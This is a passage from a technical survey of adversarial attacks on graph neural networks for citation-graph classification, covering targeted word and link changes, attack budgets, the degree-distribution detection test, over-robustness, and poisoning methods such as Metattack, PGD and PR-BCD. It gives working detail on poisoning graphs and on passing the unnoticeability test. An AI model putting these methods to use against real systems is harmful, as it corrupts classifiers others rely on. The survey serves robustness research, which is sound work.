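Takahashi ran 200 trials for each case, randomly choosing the target, the topic and the paper to alter. The graph labelled Cora-ML in these tests is really Cora.

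| GCN layers | Hops from altered paper to target | Success, "Cora-ML" | Success, CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The table mostly follows the hop limit. Attacks work up to as many hops as the model has layers, and success at that distance falls as the model gets deeper. The exceptions are two CiteSeer figures, 0.08 at three hops with two layers and 0.06 at four hops with three layers. With fixed weights and fixed citations, the altered words cannot have caused either. The model may already have assigned some targets to the chosen topic before the attack. If a model misclassifies 30% of CiteSeer papers, a wrong topic picked at random from the other five will already be its prediction about 6% of the time. But the same calculation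 gives about 3% on Cora, where Takahashi reports zero. Alternatively, the distances may have been measured incorrectly.

The high success rates also depend on changes that nobody could make to a real paper. PoisonProbe lets each word take any value between 0 and 1, so a paper can contain 0.3 of the word "bayesian". Takahashi doesn't test whether the attacks still work when these values are rounded to 0 or 1.

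The reported sizes of the changes are also inconsistent with their definition. Takahashi defines size as the Euclidean distance between the old and new word rows. With 1,433 words that each change by at most 1, this distance can't exceed √1,433, or about 37.9, yet one reported average for Cora is 44.679. The figures are probably squared distances. If so, switching one word fully on or off counts as 1, as does shifting a hundred words by 0.1 each. An average of 44.679 would then equal about 45 full switches, more than twice the number of vocabulary words in an average Cora paper.

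Success at a size limit of 1.0 is easier to interpret because squaring the limit doesn't change it. At this limit, altering a randomly chosen neighbour succeeded in more than 90% of trials on Cora and 95% on CiteSeer. Altering a node two hops away succeeded in about 40% on Cora and 80% on CiteSeer. The 0.92 for Cora in the table therefore includes many attacks that needed much larger changes.

### Choosing the paper to alter

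Takahashi also shows that the attack depends heavily on which paper is changed. For each candidate two hops from the target, the selection rule adds up 1/(number of links) over the papers in between, and the attacker picks the candidate with the highest total. This total is almost the sum in the formula for Â², but it leaves out the self-links and the candidate's own link count. With the top-ranked two-hop paper, the attack succeeded in 99% of trials on Cora and all trials on CiteSeer, and the average size of the change was 4.8 and 2.7. With the lowest-ranked paper, it succeeded in 89.5% and 97% of trials, but the average size rose to 44.7 and 48.3. The rule ignores both the papers' words and the model's weights, yet when Takahashi tried candidates with different scores for each of 200 targets, the top-ranked one needed the smallest change in 85% of cases on Cora and 90% on CiteSeer.

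An attack on one paper also causes errors on others, and Takahashi calls these errors infections. On Cora, altering a neighbour of the target caused a median of 4 other errors and a mean of 11.3. Altering a paper two hops away caused a median of 13.5 and a mean of 22.2, and every one of these attacks affected at least one other paper. The means are far above the medians because a few attacks caused very many errors. Attacks from two hops away can be expected to cause more errors because the target is at the edge of the altered paper's reach, so a change strong enough to flip the target's classification will often flip those of closer papers too.

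Takahashi tried to prevent these errors by adding a penalty for each one to the attacker's objective. This lowered the mean from 11.3 to 9.3 for neighbours but only from 22.2 to 22.1 at two hops. Takahashi describes the number of infections on CiteSeer as very small but reports averages of 7 to 13. A targeted success rate doesn't count any of these errors. They matter to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because a cluster of sudden errors around one paper is easier to notice than a single error.

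### What a single paper can do with whole words

Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, also alter one paper at a time and keep the weights fixed, but on Cora and CiteSeer they switch whole words on or off. They allow changes to 1% of the vocabulary (14 words on Cora and 37 on CiteSeer). They start from the clean graph for each test paper they attack, so each accuracy below covers many separately altered graphs.

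| Paper whose words change | Cora, % correct | CiteSeer, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 |
| Random paper within reach, not a neighbour | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Random paper within reach | 71.5 | 47.7 |
| Two random papers | 67.8 | 42.2 |
| Paper with the largest gradient | 64.4 | 37.5 |
| Neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2 | 34.5 |
| The target itself | 53.4 | 23.4 |

The order is roughly what the Â² weights predict. Picking the neighbour with the fewest links works well because that neighbour has the most weight. In the tree example, a neighbour whose only link is to the target would have a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.125. Picking by fewest links even beats choosing by gradient, which requires access to the model or a close copy. Finkelshtein and colleagues suggest that one gradient step can't distinguish between several harmful candidates.

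The attack does more damage on CiteSeer than on Cora, partly because CiteSeer papers have fewer links. The limit on changed words is also looser on CiteSeer. Finkelshtein and colleagues say they keep the number of changed words below the number in an average paper. That is true on Cora, where they allow 14 changes and the average paper has about 19 words, but on CiteSeer they allow 37 changes and the average is about 33.

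The same tests on SGC, a model that drops the ReLU and so matches the linearised form, gave similar results when the attacker was random. SGC lost 9.5 points on Cora and 21.3 on CiteSeer, while the GCN lost 9.0 and 20.8. The linear weights are therefore a good guide to the GCN in this test. They are less exact when the attacker uses the neighbour with the fewest links, where SGC lost 24.0 points on Cora and the GCN lost 19.3.

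Forcing a particular wrong topic is much harder than forcing any wrong topic. Changing a random paper within reach forced the chosen topic on 9.1% of targets on Cora and 21.6% on CiteSeer, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that an attacker can force any chosen label on any target. When the changed paper wasn't a neighbour of the target, the rates were 4.2% and 8.8%. Takahashi reports 92% and 100% at two hops for nearly the same task, with a two-layer GCN, fixed weights and a random paper. Most of the gap is probably because PoisonProbe allows fractional words and sets no limit on size. The lower figures are the better estimate for real abstracts.

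Changing a citation can lower accuracy far more than changing a paper's words. When Finkelshtein and colleagues let an attacker add or remove one link of a randomly chosen paper, accuracy fell to 70.5% on Cora and 48.2% on CiteSeer, about the same as when the attacker changed that paper's words. When the attacker could change any one link in the graph, including the target's own, accuracy fell to 29.7% and 11.9%. Finkelshtein and colleagues compare these results with earlier attacks that change several links, but the figures they take from Zügner and colleagues come from retrained models, a different version of Cora and specially selected targets, so the comparison doesn't establish which attack is stronger.

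To test how distance affects the attack, researchers trained eight-layer models and placed the attacker between one and eight hops from the target. The attack weakened with distance up to about four hops and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the extra layers learn to pass on little of their input.

Few people can edit the abstract of a published paper, but anyone can write a new paper that cites it. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks that add one new node instead of altering an existing one. In the tree example, a new paper whose only link is to the target would supply 19% of the vote, almost as much as S and its neighbours together, and the attacker would choose all of its words. In Finkelshtein and colleagues' tests on PubMed, injecting a single paper cut accuracy from 78.5% to 10.1%, while altering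 a random existing paper cut it only to 74.3%.

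## How many changes count as small

In image classification, an attacker may shift each pixel too slightly for a person to see. Citation graphs have no obvious equivalent, because a link is either present or absent and nobody can check 2,810 papers by eye. Researchers instead cap the number of changed links and treat everything under the cap as small. The caps vary widely, and some let an attacker replace every citation a paper has.

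### Budgets in edges

For an attack on one paper, the cap may be a fixed number of changes, such as one to five. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) tests one to four. Other caps depend on the target's degree, which is its number of links. Zügner and colleagues set the cap at the degree plus two, because well-connected papers are harder to attack. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) uses a percentage of the degree, up to 200%.

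For whole-graph attacks, the cap is a share of all links. Mujkanovic and colleagues use caps of up to 15%, but their main comparison uses 5% for evasion and 2.5% for poisoning. The table converts these rules into numbers of links for the largest component of each graph.

| Budget | Cora-ML | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| Degree plus two, paper with one link | 3 | 3 |
| Degree plus two, average paper | 7.7 | 5.6 |
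| 200% of degree, average paper | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| 2.5% of all links | 200 | 94 |
| 5% of all links | 399 | 188 |
| 15% of all links | 1,197 | 564 |

A limit of degree plus two allows changes equal to 300% of the degree for a paper with one link, but only 107% for a paper with 30. The two extra changes matter most for papers with few links, which are the easiest to attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of changes needed to flip a prediction is usually proportional to the degree, which is a reason to set the limit as a percentage of the degree.

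A 5% budget is larger than it sounds because the attacker can use it anywhere in the graph. In Cora-ML, it allows 399 changes, enough for separate degree-plus-two attacks on about 52 papers of average degree. A whole-graph budget can also allow far more changes to a single paper than any of the targeted budgets do.

Percentages also depend on how a study counts links, because a symmetric adjacency matrix records each link twice. The dataset table of Gosch and colleagues lists 15,962 edges for Cora-ML, which is twice the real number, but counts Cora's links only once. Five per cent of the listed Cora-ML figure would be 798 links, compared with 399 for the real number. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defines the budget as a share of the sum of all entries in the adjacency matrix, so a reader has to check whether each changed link also counts as two.

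A targeted budget of degree plus two allows an attacker five changes to a paper with three citations, enough to remove all three and add two false ones. In the tree example from the previous section, this gives the false neighbours and their neighbours 72% of the vote on the target's topic, and the target's own words the other 28%. Adding five false citations while keeping the real ones gave the false neighbours and their neighbours only 53%.

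### The degree-distribution test

Zügner and colleagues thought a budget alone might not keep an attack hidden, so they added a statistical test of whether the node degrees before and after the attack could plausibly come from the same power law. Under a power law, which many real networks roughly follow, the number of nodes with x links falls as x^(−α). They limit added words separately, according to which words already occur together.

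The test starts with the n papers that have at least d_min links and estimates the exponent as

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( dᵢ / (d_min − ½) )

where dᵢ is the degree of paper i. It does this for the original graph, for the changed graph, and for both lists of degrees pooled together. The next step is to compute how well each fitted curve explains its list, using the log-likelihood

ℓ = n ln(α − 1) + n(α − 1) ln d_min − α Σ ln dᵢ

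(Zügner and colleagues print α in place of α − 1 throughout this formula, and a plus sign before the last term. The plus sign can't be right for a power law, which makes high degrees less likely, so anyone reimplementing the test should check it.) The test statistic compares two separate curves with a single shared one:

Λ = 2 [ ℓ(before) + ℓ(after) − ℓ(pooled) ]

If the two lists are identical, Λ is zero. For large independent samples from the same power law, Λ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A conventional test at the 5% level would detect a difference only if Λ exceeded 3.84. Zügner and colleagues assume a much more suspicious observer and accept a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004, a limit that 95% of independent pairs from the same power law would exceed. The attack checks this limit for every candidate link, which takes little computation because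 changing one link alters only two degrees.

The limit is less strict than one would expect from the 95%, because the graphs before and after an attack are not independent samples. They share nearly all their links, so Λ starts at zero and grows slowly. Suppose 2,000 papers have at least d_min links and α is 2. By the formulas above, Λ reaches 0.004 when α − 1 shifts by roughly 0.2%. About half a dozen new links between papers with three links each would cause that shift, and removing links elsewhere would reverse it. A targeted attack with five changes might never reach the limit.

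Passing the test shows that the overall distribution of degrees has barely changed, but it doesn't show which papers the links join. Gosch and colleagues demonstrate this by swapping the endpoints of links. For example, a link between two papers on neural networks and a link between two papers on theory can be replaced by two links that each join a neural network paper to a theory paper. All four papers keep their degrees, so Λ doesn't change. Repeating the swap can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one. If the swapped papers also have matching degrees, the swap preserves the tendency of well-connected papers to link to each other, so a test based on that tendency would miss the attack too.

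The test also seems to hinder attackers little. Zügner and colleagues found that their attack still succeeded with the test in place, although without it Λ kept growing as the attack made more changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues leave the test out and simply limit the number of changed links. They argue that the degree distribution is one arbitrary property among many and has no clear relation to any single paper's topic. They also cite Zügner and Günnemann's finding that enforcing the test barely weakens an attack. In their view, the test acts as a weak extra defence, and most studies of defences don't use it.

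This seems the better choice for measuring a model's robustness. The test would still make sense in a study of whether a database owner could detect an attack, but the owner could check much more than node degrees.

Later work has proposed other checks. *Disttack* (2024) uses the homophily distribution, which describes how closely nodes across the graph resemble their neighbours. It reports that two earlier attacks shift this distribution a lot, while its own attack does not, which is unsurprising because that attack includes the distribution in its objective. Gosch and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which adding and removing links barely changed the distribution, but adding malicious nodes changed it a lot. The check may therefore be better at detecting fake papers than fake citations. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* treats noticeability as a separate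 limit alongside the budget, and considers attacks on Cora that adapt to each measure of it. Any proposed measure should be tested against such attacks, because an attacker who knows the check can try to satisfy it.

### When the right answer changes

Even an unnoticed attack may not be a fair test of a model. If an attacker replaces all of a paper's citations, the evidence may then favour another topic. A model that changes its prediction would be responding correctly, but the usual tests count the change as a failure.

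Gosch and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from over-robust ones with a reference classifier, whose output is taken as the right answer given the data. Both definitions require the model and the reference to agree on the clean graph. A changed graph is an adversarial example if the model changes its answer and the reference doesn't. It is an over-robust example if the reference changes its answer and the model doesn't, because the model has then failed to respond to evidence that should have changed its prediction.

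No perfect reference exists for real papers, so Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from known probabilities. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives about the same numbers of links within and between classes as in Cora. Each node also has 21 numerical features, drawn from a bell curve around its class's average. K is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. For each value of K, they trained models on ten graphs and tested them on 1,000 new nodes per graph, adding each node after training.

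Because the probabilities are known, the best possible classifier is also known. It picks the more likely class given the features, the links and the known labels. Adding a link to the wrong class or removing one to the right class always reduces the log-odds of the right class by ln[0.0063 × 0.9985 / (0.0015 × 0.9937)] ≈ 1.44. The features contribute K²/2 to the log-odds on average, which is equal to about a third of a link at K = 1, three links at K = 3 and nearly nine at K = 5. An average node has 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 outside it, so when the features are weak, two or three changes can be enough to change which class is more likely.

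The table gives the percentage of test nodes for which the best classifier's prediction changed after the attacker used the whole budget on links to nodes in the wrong class.

| Changes allowed | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
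| Degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

At K = 1, an attacker who uses the full budget of Zügner and colleagues changes the right answer for almost every node. A model that never changed its prediction under such attacks would therefore be wrong nearly every time. A single change rarely alters the right answer.

Gosch and colleagues also measured how much of a model's apparent robustness is over-robustness. They count how many changes each prediction withstands, divide by the node's degree and average over the test nodes. They then repeat the calculation, but stop counting when the right answer changes. If a prediction withstands four changes but the right answer stays the same for only the first three, a quarter of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

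The next table gives this percentage for budgets equal to the degree. The weak attack links the target to the wrong-class nodes whose features are most like its own. Nettack is the attack by Zügner and colleagues.

| Model | Weak attack, K = 0.5 | Nettack, K = 0.5 | Weak attack, K = 2 | Nettack, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 35.6 | 26.4 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| GCN | 30.3 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 0.8 |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9 | 3.6 | 10.3 | 0.5 |

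The MLP ignores links, so it gets a perfect score on ordinary robustness tests, but it is also the most over-robust model in the table. Spreading the known labels over the GCN's predictions reduces over-robustness. Gosch and colleagues say this doesn't lower accuracy. At K = 1 it raised the GCN's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.6%, but their figures show a loss of about one point when K is 3 or more.

### Why worst-case tests still help

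These results weaken absolute claims about fragility more than they weaken comparisons between models. Gosch and colleagues found that accounting for changes in the right answer can significantly change how models rank under weak attacks, but not under strong ones. A strong attack usually flips the prediction before the right answer changes. Consistent with this, less than 1% of the robustness the GCN showed against Nettack at K = 2 was over-robustness.

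Tests with small budgets can also support absolute claims about robustness. When Ngo and colleagues tested real citation graphs, one change per target caused errors on about 28% of targets. On the synthetic graphs, one change altered the right answer for only 2% to 11% of nodes with K between 0.5 and 3. The graphs and targets differ, but the gap suggests that many of the errors on the citation graphs were real failures.

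Gosch and colleagues prove that, for a newly added node, the best possible classifier has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples, so the synthetic study doesn't show that robustness must reduce accuracy. The proof doesn't show that a GCN can learn such a classifier.

### What carries over to real citations

Nobody knows the best classifier for Cora-ML or CiteSeer, so over-robustness can't be measured directly, but link counts give a rough idea of when it might begin. According to Gosch and colleagues, the average Cora-ML paper has 4.5 links within its topic and 1.2 to other topics, while the average CiteSeer paper has 2.6 and 0.9. If a paper's topic were predicted only from the majority topic among its neighbours, about four or five well-chosen changes would give a rival topic the majority in Cora-ML, and two or three in CiteSeer. A limit of degree plus two changes exceeds both numbers.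 This calculation ignores the papers' words, which would keep the original topic correct through more changes.

It is also unclear which value of K is closest to a real graph. On Cora, with few labels, the GCN beats both the MLP and label propagation. Among the synthetic graphs, this first happens at K = 2, where a budget of degree plus two edge changes can change the right answer for 80.5% of nodes rather than nearly all of them. The match is loose because the synthetic graphs have two classes and far more labelled nodes than Cora.

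Gosch and colleagues also tested a GCN on Cora-ML in the inductive setting. They linked each target paper to papers on one wrong topic, starting with the most similar, until the prediction changed. For targets that started with one link, the median prediction withstood more than ten false links. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most robust predictions are over-robust and that the GCN's known fragility comes from the least robust quarter. This is plausible, but linking to similar papers is a weak attack, and the words in the target papers may justify some of the robustness.

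A more basic objection to applying the idea here is that false citations don't change what a paper is about, so its true topic stays the same however many an attacker adds. In the synthetic study, by contrast, the right answer is the best guess from the altered data. A model that keeps its original prediction would still be correct about an attacked paper. But it would tend to be wrong about a genuine paper with the same words and links, and it can't distinguish the two from the altered graph alone. Over-robustness is therefore a real problem if such genuine papers are common, but much less of one if most unusual citation patterns are forged.

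### Reporting a budget

A targeted result should give the target's degree and the number of changed links, counting each link once. It should cover every budget from one change to the maximum, because a single figure at a budget of degree plus two mixes real failures with cases where the right answer has changed. This need not take extra work, since Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that an attack that adds changes one at a time also produces the results for all smaller budgets. Claims that a model is fragile should be based mainly on results with one or two changes. Larger budgets are useful for comparing models, provided the attack is strong.

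For a whole-graph attack, the report should give the number and percentage of links changed, and the largest number of changes at any one paper. It should also give the accuracy of an MLP on the same split, because once an attack pushes a model below that level, testing larger budgets adds little.

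## Testing attacks on the accuracy of the whole graph

In a whole-graph attack, the attacker has to decide which papers to go after as well as which links to change. Zügner and Günnemann write the poisoning version as two nested problems, where L is the classification loss:

- Outer problem: among all graphs Ĝ within the budget, find the one that maximises L(θ*, Ĝ) over the unlabelled papers.
- Inner problem: θ* is the set of weights that minimises L(θ, Ĝ) over the labelled papers.

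The inner problem is ordinary training on the changed graph, so checking one candidate graph exactly means training a model on it. There are far too many candidates to check this way. With a budget of 5% on Cora-ML, the attacker picks 399 of 3.9 million node pairs, which can be done in over 10^1700 ways.

### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann's attack, Metattack, avoids this search by estimating how a slight change in each link would affect the loss after training. The attacker "unrolls" training by recording every step and differentiating back through all of them. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and each training step moves θ half the remaining distance towards a value g that depends on one link. If g rises slightly, θ rises by half as much after one step, three-quarters as much after two and seven-eighths as much after three. Unrolling captures this effect, which an attacker who treated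 θ as fixed would take to be zero.

The surrogate is the simplified GCN without the ReLU. The attack runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and use its predictions as stand-in labels for the unlabelled papers.
2. Start again from random weights and train the surrogate on the current graph for 100 steps, using only the real labels.
3. Compute the loss on the unlabelled papers with the stand-in labels, and take its gradient with respect to every entry of A, back through all 100 steps.
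4. Reverse the sign of the gradient for pairs that already have a link, because the only possible change there is a removal. Flip the pair with the highest score.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget is used up.

Two constraints apply to every flip: no paper may lose its last link, and the graph must pass the degree-distribution test. (Anyone reimplementing the attack should follow the paper's pseudocode. The formula in its main text has the opposite sign, and would pick the change that helps the model most.)

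The attacker needs step 1 because they don't know the true topics of the unlabelled papers. Zügner and Günnemann also tried a version without it, called Meta-Train, which maximises the loss on the labelled papers instead. They reasoned that a model that can't fit its training papers will probably do badly on the rest. They call the version with guessed labels Meta-Self.

The table shows the percentage of unlabelled papers that a GCN misclassified after training on the attacked graph. After training on the clean graph, the GCN misclassified 16.6% in Cora-ML and 28.5% in CiteSeer. DICE is a simple baseline that randomly removes links within topics and adds links between topics.

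| Attack | Cora-ML, 1% | 5% | 10% | CiteSeer, 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 16.6 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 28.4 | 28.9 | 29.7 |
| Gradient with weights treated as fixed | 16.6 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 28.2 |
| Meta-Train | 16.2 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 28.3 | 30.3 | 31.8 |
| Meta-Self | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 38.6 |
| Metattack with true labels | 16.2 | 21.0 | 34.8 | 30.1 | 34.2 | 40.1 |

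Metattack has almost no effect when it changes 1% of the links, which is 80 links in Cora-ML. At 5%, its Meta-Self variant raises the error rate by 7.9 percentage points. That is about 200 more errors among 2,529 unlabelled papers, or about one for every two changed links.

The second row shows that the attack depends heavily on the unrolling. Without it, changing 5% of the links lowers accuracy by 0.6 points on Cora-ML and not at all on CiteSeer. In another test that supports this, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML, then tried the weights trained on each graph on the other. With weights from the clean graph, the model still classified 83% of papers correctly on the poisoned graph, down from 85%. With weights from the poisoned graph, it got only about half right, even on the clean graph. Metattack therefore lowers accuracy almost entirely by corrupting the weights.

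Guessing the labels weakens the attack only a little. With the true labels, Metattack did slightly better on CiteSeer at 10% and worse on Cora-ML at 5%, which suggests that the greedy search limits the attack more than the guesses do. The search is clearly not finding the worst graph, because the error on Cora-ML at 5% rose from 24.5% to 29.7% when Zügner and Günnemann trained the surrogate for only 10 steps instead of 100. They say that shorter training may harm the attack, and on CiteSeer it did (29.9% error instead of 34.6%), but the Cora-ML result means that 399 changes can do considerably more damage than their main table reports.

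Metattack also requires access to most of the graph. When the attacker had access to only 30% of the papers, changing 10% of the links raised the error to 21.2% on Cora-ML, compared with 34.5% with full access. On CiteSeer the error was 28.7%, about the same as on the clean graph.

### Falling below a words-only model

On CiteSeer, changing 5% of the citation links is enough to make the GCN less accurate than logistic regression on the words alone, according to Zügner and Günnemann's plot. The attack lowers the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 65.4%, so its original lead over logistic regression was at most six points.

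The GCN has a larger lead on Cora over an MLP, which uses only the papers' words. With bigger budgets, Metattack pushed the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML below 50%, while an MLP gets 55% on Cora with only 140 labels, so the attacked GCN is probably less accurate than the MLP there too. But Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs, and a proper comparison would train both models on the same split.

### Adjusting every link at once

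Metattack never revises an earlier choice. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead adjust all node pairs together. They give each pair a number s between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair alone and 1 flips it completely. Allowing fractional links during the search makes ordinary gradient methods usable. Each round of the method, called projected gradient descent (PGD), first moves every s in the direction that hurts the model. The projection step then brings the total back within the budget by subtracting the same amount μ from every s and cutting the results off at 0 and 1.

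For example, suppose the budget is two changes and the values for four pairs have reached 1.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Limiting each value to between 0 and 1 leaves a total of 2.4, which exceeds the budget. Subtracting μ = 0.15 from each value first gives 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 2. Xu and colleagues find μ by bisection.

After 200 rounds, the values of s may still be fractions, but each pair must either flip or not. Xu and colleagues therefore treat each s as the probability that its pair flips, and draw 20 random sets of flips. In the example, the first pair always flips and the second flips three times in four. They discard any draw that flips three pairs, since it exceeds the budget, and keep the remaining set that does the most damage.

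This version attacks a model with fixed weights. For a model that retrains, the attack alternates between 20 training steps for the model and one projected gradient step for the attacker. The table gives error rates with 5% of links changed. Before any links were changed, the fixed model misclassified 18.2% of test papers on Cora and 28.9% on CiteSeer.

| Attack | Cora, fixed model | CiteSeer, fixed model | Cora, retrained | CiteSeer, retrained |
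|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 | | |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| PGD | 28.0 | 36.0 | | |
| Alternating version | 26.4 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 37.5 |

Metattack looks weak against the fixed model and strong against the retrained one, as expected of an attack that works by affecting the trained weights. An evasion test with Metattack is therefore an easy one for a defence to pass. The retrained columns are less reliable than the others because their weights come from the alternating procedure itself. Xu and colleagues warn that these weights may be poorly trained, which would add errors unrelated to the attack.

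Each increase in the attack budget also adds less error than the one before. On Cora with fixed weights, PGD raised the error from 18.1% to 27.9% with a budget of 5% of links, and to 32.7%, 36.7% and 40.2% with budgets of 10%, 15% and 20%.

### Searching a large graph in blocks

PGD stores one number for every pair of papers. That is easy on Cora-ML, but *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory needed for PubMed's 19,717 papers at about 20 gigabytes. The paper's alternative, PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent), runs the same procedure on a random block of pairs. After each round, it keeps the pairs whose values are still above zero and replaces the others with new random pairs. If that would keep more than half of the block, it also replaces the pairs with the lowest values, so that at least half of the block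 is new. Later it stops replacing pairs and only refines their values. A greedy version, GR-BCD, flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block.

Memory use then depends on the size of the block, not the graph. A block of a million pairs would hold a quarter of all pairs in Cora-ML but less than 0.01% of those in ogbn-arxiv. The attack never considers most pairs in a large graph but still works, presumably because many different links do nearly the same damage.

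On Cora-ML, where both methods fit in memory, sampling did not weaken the attack. With 10% of links changed and the model's weights fixed, a GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 66.2% under PGD, 64.5% under PR-BCD and 62.2% under GR-BCD. On ogbn-arxiv, Geisler and colleagues trained a model and attacked it in under two minutes. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links lowered accuracy to below 60%, roughly that of an MLP, which suggests that large graphs are no safer than Cora-ML.

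### Budget wasted on papers that are already wrong

A gradient attack maximises a smoother loss instead of the number of errors, because that number changes in jumps. The choice of loss matters much more here than in a targeted attack. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −ln(probability of the true topic), averaged over papers. It keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so an attacker can raise it without causing any new errors.

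The table covers five papers in a problem with two topics, assuming that one changed link lowers any paper's margin by 1, measured on the raw scores. It shows how much each loss would rise if the attacker used that change on each paper in turn. The Carlini–Wagner loss, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, is minus the margin for correctly classified papers and zero for the rest. The third loss is tanh(−margin), which levels off at large positive and large negative margins.

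| Margin before and after | New error? | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 3 | no | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| 2 → 1 | no | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 → −0.5 | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| −2 → −3 | already wrong | 0.92 | 0 | 0.03 |
| −4 → −5 | already wrong | 0.99 | 0 | 0.001 |

Of the three losses, only the tanh loss leads an attacker to use the link on the paper where it causes a new error. Cross-entropy leads the attacker to the paper that is already most badly misclassified, and Carlini–Wagner to one that is safely classified correctly.

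Geisler and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they attacked PubMed with a budget of 1% of its links. Under cross-entropy, much of the budget went to papers with negative margins. They also tried the simplest repair, averaging cross-entropy over correctly classified papers only. This doubled the loss of accuracy in a greedy attack on PubMed but hardly helped in PGD, where they suggest that papers may oscillate around the boundary. Once a paper flips, the gradient no longer strengthens its links, the projection shrinks them, and the paper flips back. With the tanh loss, the gradient continues to strengthen the links for a while after the flip.

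The waste is worst when the budget is small compared with the number of papers, so it probably matters less on Cora than on PubMed. But Metattack and the PGD attack of Xu and colleagues both use averaged cross-entropy in their main versions, so if a defence is tested only against these, part of its score may be due to the attacks' choice of loss. EvA, the gradient-free attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, avoids the problem because it directly minimises accuracy.

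### Which links the attacks change

Zügner and Günnemann sorted the changes that Meta-Self made to Cora-ML:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Links removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |
| Links added | 9.4% | 71.4% |

As usually described, attacks add links between papers on different topics, but chance alone would produce much the same pattern. About 99.8% of the pairs of papers in Cora-ML have no link, so flipping pairs at random would almost always add links. With topic sizes like Cora's, about 82% of those added links would join different topics, compared with 88% for Meta-Self. Meta-Self differs more noticeably from chance in how often it removes links.

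Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, explain theoretically why attacks tend to link papers on different topics. They analyse a two-layer GCN without the ReLU on an idealised homophilous graph, in which papers near the target all have the same number of links and the same share of same-topic neighbours. They prove that a single change can hurt the target only if it lowers homophily. They then ran Nettack with one change per target. All 150 effective changes on Cora lowered homophily, and 149 of them added a link. On CiteSeer, all 121 effective changes added links between papers on different topics.

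Many changes lower homophily without doing much harm, so the converse of the proof's result is false. Zhu and colleagues also found that the model's predictions matter more than the true classes. In a Facebook network with weak homophily, only half of the effective changes lowered homophily as measured by the true classes, but all of them lowered it as measured by the GCN's predicted classes. This may explain some of the edges that Metattack adds between papers on the same topic, because its surrogate will have misclassified some of those papers.

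False links differ more clearly from real ones in the words of the papers they connect. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measures the overlap between two papers with the Jaccard index, the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two papers with 19 vocabulary words each, four of them in common, score 4/34, or 0.12. In one example, Nettack removed a target's link to a paper with a score of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. A gradient attack on confidently classified papers also left them with many more neighbours of low similarity. These results come from targeted attacks on a graph labelled Cora-ML that has Cora's 2,708 papers. They are good evidence about false links around a chosen target, but Metattack's links could look different. Several defences nevertheless start by deleting links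 between dissimilar papers.

Attackers also tend to use papers with few links. *GUARD* (2022) ran three targeted attacks on Cora and recorded which papers they linked to the targets. Most of these papers had at most two links, and the same 50 papers accounted for almost 90% of the selections. This tendency follows from how the GCN weights links. Metattack shows it only slightly. Zügner and Günnemann found no clear difference between Metattack's added links and ordinary ones in the degrees of the papers, the distance between them before the attack, or the number of shortest paths that run through the link.

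### Where the links go

Metattack concentrates its changes around the labelled papers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, ran it on Cora's largest component with 10% of papers labelled for training. With a 5% budget, 251 of its 253 changes involved at least one labelled paper, compared with about 19% expected for random pairs. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same concentration. With 20% of all links changed, Metattack had made more changes between pairs of labelled papers than there were original links between them.

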